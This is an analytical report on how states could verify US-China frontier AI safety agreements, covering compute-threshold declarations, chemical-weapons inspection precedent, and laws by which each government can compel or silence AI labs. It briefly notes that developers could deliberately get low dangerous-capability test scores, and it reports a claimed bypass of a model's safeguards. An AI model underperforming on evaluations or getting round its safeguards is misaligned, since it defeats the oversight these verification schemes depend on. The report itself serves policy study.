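# Verifying International AI Safety Commitments When Private Labs Answer to the State

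## What states would promise, and how a promise is checked

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence to judge whether a party is keeping its commitment. Verification of AI safety commitments applies that idea to promises states might make to one another about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No treaty yet limits how anyone develops these models, so work on verification consists of proposals, technical research on monitoring, and comparisons with older agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models.

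The older agreements mostly dealt with things that governments owned, such as the missiles Washington and Moscow counted in each other's arsenals. Frontier models belong to companies, so a state that signs an agreement on AI makes a promise about the conduct of private firms under its authority. The state can order a laboratory to open its records to foreign inspectors, but it can also order the laboratory to secretly train a model for the army and turn the inspectors away. A foreign government cannot tell a company's honest denial from one made under orders, so it cannot treat the company's word as independent evidence.

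### Pledges, laws and agreements between states

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Such a pledge can influence what a company does, but the company wrote it and can change it without any government breaking an obligation to another.

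Domestic law is stronger because a regulator can demand documents and impose penalties. Its weakness is that a foreign government sees at most the regulator's conclusion, and the state that passed the law can exempt its own military work without telling anyone.

Only an agreement between states gives one government the right to ask another for proof. It also makes each state answerable for what happens under its jurisdiction, so a government cannot dismiss an unreported project in a private data centre as a business matter. Such an agreement still depends on the other two kinds of commitment, because domestic law has to oblige companies to cooperate and the companies' internal procedures have to produce the records that an outsider would examine.

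### What an outsider could check

A promise about "safe AI" is too vague to verify until someone turns it into claims that evidence could support or contradict. The claims discussed for frontier AI differ greatly in how much evidence is available to check them.

Compute, the amount of calculation used, leaves the most evidence. A training run, the long calculation that produces a model from data, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, defends monitoring training compute in the near term for these reasons, and adds that the evidence can appear before the model is finished. He does not regard it as a permanent measure. Better algorithms get more capability from the same calculation, and a model can gain new abilities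 without a new training run by using more computation for reasoning while in use.

A claim that a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities is harder to check. Logs can show that someone ran a test, but it takes judgement to decide whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. A developer that wants a low score can get one in many ways that are hard to detect.

Security claims concern theft and leakage, especially of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. An inspector can examine locks, access lists and network connections, but nobody can easily show that no second copy of the weights exists, and the state itself may have taken one.

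Limits on use leave the least evidence. A promise to keep an AI system out of some military decision governs what happens inside a command post, possibly during a war, and a software update can change the system's role overnight. Most of what governments have agreed about AI so far consists of limits on use.

### The reference agreement

Daley analyzes what he calls a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China each agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Runs above that threshold are forbidden unless the state has declared them and they are open to monitoring. Daley doesn't specify the threshold. This report sets it at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs) and uses the resulting "reference agreement" as its running example. That threshold is a hundred times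 the amount at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Each state passes a law that binds its laboratories, its cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power) and the operators of large computing clusters. These firms generate records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat, which the two states govern jointly, receives a narrow set of those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something doesn't match, the secretariat requests managed access, a visit with negotiated limits on what the visitors see. The two states agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are.

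Daley considers only two countries to keep the bargain simple, but a working version would need the cooperation of every other state that hosts large numbers of the relevant chips.

The agreement lets either side train a model as large as it likes, provided it announces the run and accepts the checks. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, and that makes it easier to reach. A state that honors a cap gives up models it could have built, so it may lose its position if the other side cheats successfully even once. Under a duty to warn, the honest state keeps building, and if the other side cheats, it loses only notice of one project, which it lacks today anyway. It can therefore accept less certainty that the other side is complying.

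The bargain still has to attract both sides, which Daley explicitly assumes without showing. A duty to warn makes sense if both governments expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if being caught by surprise would force an emergency response whose harm outweighs the benefits of secrecy. If one side came to believe that a large enough lead would be decisive and permanent, it would have every reason to refuse, however good the monitoring technology, because warning helps whoever is behind.

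### Detecting, attributing and responding in time

Suppose that a state breaks the reference agreement. Verification then has three jobs, and success at one does not bring success at the others.

Detection means finding evidence of an undeclared run above the threshold, past or ongoing. The clearest case is a hidden cluster, which the other side has to find by noticing a building, a power supply or a gap in the chip inventory.

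Attribution means establishing who is responsible. A developer could split one large run among several firms or countries so that each part falls below 10^27, and monitors may see every part but fail to add them up. Rented computing power makes attribution harder. Chinese entities can rent it in data centres outside China, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on the chips such centres use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If a suspicious run appears in a third country, the evidence has to connect the chips to a customer and the customer to a government before anyone can accuse a state of a breach.

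The remaining difficulty is time. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, performs 10^20 operations per second and reaches 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If monitoring takes 90 days to detect and confirm the run, less than four weeks remain for diplomacy. With three times as many chips, the run takes 39 days, and the confirmation arrives after the model exists. Somebody can copy a finished model in hours, and inspectors cannot take it back. Daley concludes that a system this slow provides information but no warning. He therefore wants signed records from the hardware during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that escalate from closer inspection to loss of access to the other side's market.

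Instruments alone cannot settle how good the evidence must be. Daley recalls the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate, not a scientific calculation. The treaty reached later that year did not cover underground tests.

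Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also point to a real technique for muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Sceptics chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the chance of getting caught. Daley, following the historian Nancy Gallagher, expects the same dispute over a compute threshold, with the two sides disagreeing about how large an undeclared training run the system must catch, with what probability, and how fast. He also expects some objections to be traps, since a determined opponent can present any imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is worthless.

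### The chemical precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, which it defines by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that are on none of the convention's three lists, called "schedules", which serve mainly to direct monitoring. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with modest commercial uses that pose a significant risk, such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient of some inks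 and is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, including the United States and China, which have both belonged from the start. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the work and considers doubts about compliance. Each member state also has a national authority that collects reports from companies and deals with the inspectors.

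The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest arms control precedent for frontier AI, because OPCW inspectors routinely enter private factories whose ordinary business is legal. Nuclear inspectors visit private plants too, but nuclear material has few civilian users and governments already license them tightly. The Biological Weapons Convention covers an industry at least as dual-use as chemicals, and Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. But that convention has no standing inspectorate, and negotiations to add a verification system failed, partly over commercial secrets.

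Testing an AI model is less conclusive than testing a chemical sample. An OPCW inspector can run a sample through an instrument and compare the result with a library of known substances, and sarin gives the same result in any country. No instrument detects dangerous capabilities from a model's weights. Evaluators have to give the model questions and tasks and judge its answers, and two competent teams may disagree. Chemical inspectors also need judgement, since a sample cannot show what its owner meant to do with it, but they start out agreeing on what the substance is, whereas AI inspectors would also have to argue about what the model can do. This is the main reason to base the reference agreement on compute, which people can count, even though it is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities.

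### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments began discussing AI before they were considering any proposal of this kind. Fudan University traces the official dialogue to the meeting of presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. A first round of talks followed in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

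Contact resumed in May 2026, when the two governments agreed during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in late September, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

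On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

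Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

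None of these steps includes verification. The incident channel carries only what the sender decides to report, so the other side cannot tell from silence whether an incident has occurred. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings are limits on use, and neither government has offered the other a way to check compliance. None of the steps sets a threshold, creates a duty to declare training runs or grants a right to see records.

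Statements by American officials also give reason to doubt that Daley's condition holds. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way may believe that a duty to warn would help its rival.

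Exchanging testing methods might still help prepare for a political agreement. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint technical work can come first. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that were later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He adds that two decades would be too long for AI. The joint trials he proposes would test what monitoring systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning, whereas Bessent spoke only of testing models.

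## How law ties AI developers to the state in China and the United States

Under any agreement between the United States and China, most of the evidence about a training run will come from inside a company, and that company's government can compel it to help, order it to keep quiet or forbid it to give information to foreigners. Inspectors under the reference agreement would rely largely on the company's signed statement about its training runs, its machine logs and what its staff tell them. Each kind of order damages this evidence differently, and outsiders can see only part of the damage.

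### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy for sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. It is not a law that puts every company at the army's disposal, though discussions of Chinese AI often treat it as one. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission, with him as chairman, to direct it. Officials carry it out mainly with money, contracts and introductions. Since 2018, for example, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. According to Asia Society, these groups spot commercial breakthroughs locally and connect them to military users.

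A company can legally turn such a group away, but it may lose goodwill that it needs elsewhere. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must approve generative AI services, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has gained influence over AI firms that want to restructure abroad. The duties that police and security agencies can enforce come from laws on intelligence, defence, data and secrecy.

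### Chinese orders to help

Foreign critics most often cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for necessary support, though the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand". Anyone who obstructs the agencies faces a warning or up to fifteen days in detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

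An order to train a model for the army would fit better under the defence statutes, since such training is not obviously intelligence work. The National Defence Law, revised in December 2020, obliges companies to support national defence and to take part in it as the law provides. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets local governments requisition civilian facilities, equipment and sites, which would include a data centre, once the state has declared a mobilisation and its own reserves fall short. The owners must accept, and the state must compensate them. But a mobilisation needs a decision by the legislature's standing committee and an order from the president, so Beijing could hardly use this power to take over a cluster secretly in peacetime.

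Several Chinese laws give the security agencies access to data. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily's English text, 2021) obliges organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agency must first complete "strict approval formalities", which take place inside the state without a judge. Article 41 of the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, obliges telecommunications operators and internet service providers to assist investigations of espionage. The Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to give technical support to the police and state security since it took effect in 2017. The legislature amended that law in October 2025. According to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity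 Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the most notable changes concern state support for AI, both to strengthen cybersecurity and to make AI programs more secure.

Suppose the Chinese army orders a laboratory to train a model using 3 × 10^27 operations without declaring the run. The laboratory's signed statement that it has declared everything would then be false, but the signature would still be valid because it proves only who signed. Logs are harder to falsify, since an operator cannot quietly delete a run from a machine whose records the secretariat already receives. The army would therefore use machines that send the secretariat nothing, and the logs from all the other machines would be accurate but would not show the run. Staff are a greater threat to secrecy, because a run of that size needs skilled engineers, and one of them might become a whistleblower. However, management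 can confine the knowledge to a small team, and everyone else will then deny the run in good faith.

### Chinese orders to keep quiet

Article 7 imposes a duty of secrecy alongside the duty to help, and the Counter-Espionage Law contains similar duties. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in February 2024, is much broader, covering areas such as defence, economic development, and science and technology. Under this law, people who leave posts with access to secrets may not go abroad or take certain jobs without permission for a period after leaving. The 2024 revision also requires government bodies and other organisations to protect "work secrets", a new category of matters that fall short of state secrets but could still do some harm if they leaked.

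A company can obey a secrecy order without making a false statement. If state security copied a model's weights from a laboratory's servers, the laboratory could still list its own training runs correctly without revealing the copy. The state could also classify the log entries for a military run, which would make it a crime for an operator to pass them to the secretariat. An engineer who answers "I can't discuss that" in an interview suggests that secret work exists, so a well-prepared engineer will deny it. The travel restrictions would also make it hard to interview former staff in a third country, where they might speak more freely.

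### Chinese bans on telling foreigners

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to an overseas "judicial or law enforcement body" without approval from Chinese authorities (English text, Cyber Policy Portal database). The authorities handle foreign requests for data under Chinese law and the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. For a serious violation, a company can be fined up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, lists the article among China's blocking statutes, laws that stop companies from complying with foreign legal demands. Soon after the law was adopted, the law firm Jones Day (2021) warned that the ban might also cover evidence that foreign parties collect for civil disputes.

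The article might not apply to the reference agreement's secretariat, because the secretariat would not be a court or police force and China would help govern it. A careful company would still ask for permission before handing over its logs.

Individuals face a greater danger under the Counter-Espionage Law. Article 4, in China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), covers stealing or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, and "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security. The 2023 revision added this last category. The law does not list what the category includes, so an engineer who describes a training cluster to a foreign inspector cannot know beforehand whether the description is a crime.

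A treaty, with a Chinese law to implement it, could remove this obstacle by making the same disclosure legal, because Article 36 already refers to treaties and Article 4 covers only illegal provision. An inspector would also notice a refusal, because the missing record or absent witness would be on a list. Secret orders to help or keep quiet are harder to deal with. China could promise never to issue them, but the United States could check that promise only by finding what the orders were meant to hide.

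If the treaty route requires Chinese authorities to approve every record, they can select what the secretariat receives. Sending records straight from the hardware to the secretariat under a general permission would avoid this problem.

### How far the Chinese laws reach

Many foreign analysts read the National Intelligence Law as open-ended. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes citizens' duty to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies, and adds that the law makes those agencies supporters of Party rule. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law marked a shift from defence to offence. Earlier statutes had obliged citizens to help catch foreign spies, while this one obliged them to help the state's own intelligence work.

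Other scholars stress the limits in the text. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who edits the website China Law Translate, points out that Article 7 states a general principle, as Chinese statutes often do. The law also requires agencies to act lawfully and to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Even so, Daum thinks the authorities have so many other ways to obtain cooperation that the wording of this one statute matters little. Donald Clarke of George Washington University made a similar point in 2019 about Huawei, the telecommunications company, which had relied on a Chinese law firm's opinion that no statute could force it to install back doors in its equipment. Clarke replied that a company has to be able to resist an unlawful demand, and that he saw no institution in China that would protect one that did.

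Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies do resist the state, at least over commercial data. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023 to build a national data market, has met resistance when it tried to list what data companies hold, according to Asia Society. Both cases involved economic regulators, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond to the army or the Ministry of State Security, which have more power and whose dealings with companies are less visible to the public.

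Beijing rejects the open-ended reading. The Foreign Ministry cites the law's protection of lawful rights and has repeatedly said that China has never asked companies to collect or provide data located abroad in breach of local law, and never will. Even if that is entirely true, it concerns spying abroad, not the state's power to direct a company's work inside China, where an undeclared training run would most likely take place.

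The disagreement matters less for verification than for a decision such as whether to buy Huawei equipment, which depends on how likely an order is. A treaty partner needs to know whether it would find out about an order, and Daum and Clarke offer no more reassurance than Tanner on that question.

### What companies supply to the Chinese military

Chinese companies may not need to be ordered to work with the military, because many of them want its contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that the Chinese authorities published between January 2023 and December 2024. CSET, which published the study, says that the older state defence groups still lead but that newer suppliers play a consequential role. Army Recognition, a defence news site, reports that 1,560 organisations won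 at least one contract and 338 won more than one. It also reports that nontraditional vendors, which are companies outside the state-owned defence sector, won 764 contracts and made up close to three-quarters of the repeat winners.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of the army's public requests for proposals from the same two years and found that it wants AI in every domain of warfare. The requests include systems that support commanders' decisions and software that combines data from many sensors.

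The figures show that private firms routinely and openly sell AI to the army. They do not establish that any leading laboratory trains large models for it, because they cover AI of every kind, from image recognition to logistics, and public notices leave out secret purchases. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, examined hundreds of procurement documents that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, and found that private companies won most of the contracts to integrate them. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a contractor can download a model and adapt it for a command post without asking the company. DeepSeek could therefore truthfully sign a statement that it does no military work while the army uses its model.

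### The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American law also lets the state compel help. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government contracts that national defence requires and perform them ahead of other work. The act also allows the government to demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a tenth of the reference agreement's threshold. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025.

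In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Anthropic had supplied intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, demanded the right to "all lawful uses". On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or the department might invoke the act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

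Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The government did not use the act. Trump instead ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, but the August ruling remained in effect. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations.

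An American laboratory refused the U.S. military, and the public knew within days. This does not show that a laboratory could refuse an order under the Defense Production Act, because the government did not issue one.

According to the court record, Anthropic cannot technically enforce its limits on military use and does not directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The version of Claude for national security customers records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. If a foreign inspector asked Anthropic what the Pentagon does with Claude, the company could supply its contract and little else. DeepSeek would be in much the same position, for a different reason.

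### American orders to keep quiet

The FBI can demand certain customer records from a communications provider with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval in advance, and can forbid the recipient to disclose it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, can order a provider to assist with surveillance and protect its secrecy. Providers may publish the number of demands they receive only in broad ranges. Some American companies publish "warrant canaries", regular statements that they have received no secret orders, and stop if they receive one. The discussion site Reddit dropped such a statement from its transparency report in 2016, and its users inferred that it had received a secret order. American courts have not settled whether the government could force a company to keep publishing a canary that had become false.

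These orders concern customers' communications and records, so they could not by themselves hide a training run, but classified work could. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after eighteen months of vetting, and other AI companies also do classified work. Employees with clearances sign agreements that bind them for life, and someone who described a classified training run to a Chinese inspector could go to prison. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Thousands of such orders are in force, and one could cover a new training method.

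The US government also controls much of what outsiders could learn from tests. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological proliferation risk in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, Asia Society reports. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Officials use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models the order covers. The United States would therefore have to change its own rules before it could tell China which models it considers dangerous, or why.

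### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign person access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, though it said publicly that it disagreed with the order. Violating the order could have led to criminal penalties, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

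Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground had ever supported a ban on using a model over the internet. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible. He thought it fitted model weights best, since anyone with enough computing power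 can run a copy of them, and that its application to ordinary users was far from clear. A critique in Harvard Law Review also objects that the letter controlled the models themselves without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Even the reason for the order is in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account, which is that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official saying much the same. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. CFR reports, without endorsing it, a third explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version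 of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

On 26 June, the department relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only, for a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, which also reports the end of the controls.

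An order of this kind would stop an inspection under the reference agreement. Chinese, Dutch and Japanese members of the secretariat could not query a controlled model. At a laboratory with many foreign staff, the engineers best able to explain a log might also be barred from the model it describes. A treaty could grant inspectors a standing licence, just as it could lift China's Article 36. But the June letter took effect the same evening, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department, which would have to answer to Beijing for a broken promise, might learn of the next letter only when the company did.

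The rules since June are no clearer to outsiders. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the executive order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the export order turned the voluntary framework into licensing in practice. The administration has not published the framework. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An American laboratory therefore could not look up whether it was allowed to cooperate with foreign inspectors.

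### Courts, publicity and room to refuse

Both governments can compel, silence and restrict AI companies, but an American company has far better means of resisting. It can sue and may win, as Anthropic did in August. Chinese courts do not hear suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and the National Intelligence Law offers only a right to complain to the authorities about abuse. No Chinese developer is known to have published a security order it received and then challenged it in open court.

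However, government orders can take effect long before American courts rule on them. Six months passed between Anthropic's blacklisting and the ruling in its favour. In June the company complied with the Commerce Department's controls before contesting them. One of its customers sued, but the department ended the controls itself within three weeks. Court cases can also be secret. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order before secret courts in 2007 and 2008. The government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. The court records became public only in 2014.

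American officials also have to explain their actions more often. Congress questioned Kessler within five weeks of the letter, and by then journalists and lawyers had published much of its substance. However, the department has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters and does not normally publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. China's statutes are public and available in several translations, but their use against a particular company almost never becomes public.

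These differences help verification less than one might expect. American courts protect a company that wants to refuse government demands, but that does not help a foreign government when the company is willing to cooperate. Most companies that work for either military have chosen to. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns, and the Chinese army has hundreds of private suppliers. Beijing has little reason to treat a laboratory with a Top Secret clearance as an independent witness. Asia Society observes that close cooperation between Washington and the leading AI firms strengthens the Chinese perception that these firms are becoming part of the national security state.

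The openness of American politics lets China learn a good deal about American laboratories through lawsuits, hearings and leaks, without any treaty, though not about their classified work. The United States has no comparable source in China, so American negotiators would have reason to ask for more intrusive checks there than they would accept at home. China would probably reject terms that were unequal on paper. Equal terms would require American companies to admit inspectors, even though China needs inspections less than the United States does.

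## Declarations: how a treaty reaches private firms

Inspectors can routinely visit a company only if they know that its site exists and roughly what happens there. Under the CWC they learn this from declarations, formal reports in which each state lists the sites and activities the treaty covers. The OPCW has no power over companies and does not collect reports from them, so all its written information about them comes through governments.

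### One declaration from start to finish

Article VII of the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the state to do. The state must enforce the ban through criminal law that also covers its citizens' actions abroad. It must also set up a national authority and inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed.

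Many states have done this only in part. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 member states had a national authority by July 2025, but only 130 had reported laws that covered all the basic measures. Another 36 had partial laws, and 27 had no law or had not reported one. These figures rely on states' own reports, and only nine of the 27 answered that year's request for an update. A reference agreement covering every country with large numbers of AI chips would probably have similar gaps for years.

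Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to report what they do and to admit OPCW inspectors. The British national authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

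Suppose a British ink maker used three tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient, in 2025. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, sets the reporting threshold for this type of chemical at one tonne a year, so the company enters its figures in the national authority's secure online database early in 2026. If it had planned this use, it would also have filed a forecast in 2024, because a state must declare expected activities with Schedule 2 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins. The authority combines the company's figures with those of other firms and sends the national declaration to the OPCW through an encrypted channel by 31 March. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025.

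The company itself has no contact with the OPCW unless inspectors visit, and they would not visit routinely, because three tonnes is below the inspection threshold. If the company stopped using thiodiglycol, it would still have to declare the site for a while, because the rule covers the previous three years.

### Thresholds

The more dangerous a chemical is, the lower the quantity at which a state must declare it. The threshold is one kilogram for BZ, a Schedule 2 chemical that armies once developed to incapacitate soldiers, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene. According to *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections generally start at ten times the declaration threshold. The table lists the thresholds and the number of sites that the OPCW (2025) reported for the end of 2024.

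| Category | Declaration threshold per year | Inspection threshold per year | Declarable sites | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any permitted production facility, except small research laboratories | None | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 |
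| Other chemical production facilities | 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 |
| Total | | | 5,502 | 5,072 |

These sites are in 80 states. More than four-fifths of them are "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals not on any of the three schedules. States declare them because similar equipment could produce weapons. The threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because these elements are used in chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur.

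The declaration forms limit how much a competitor could learn. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) requires only a range for the output of a Schedule 3 chemical, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Other chemical production facilities report broad product groups.

States also add up smaller quantities. In 2025 only nine British organisations declared Schedule 2 sites and none declared a Schedule 3 site, but 253 reported smaller quantities of these chemicals. Britain sets no minimum for these reports, and the authority used them to calculate national totals. Without such totals, a buyer could spread its purchases across many small firms and stay out of the declarations.

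### Late reports and mismatched transfers

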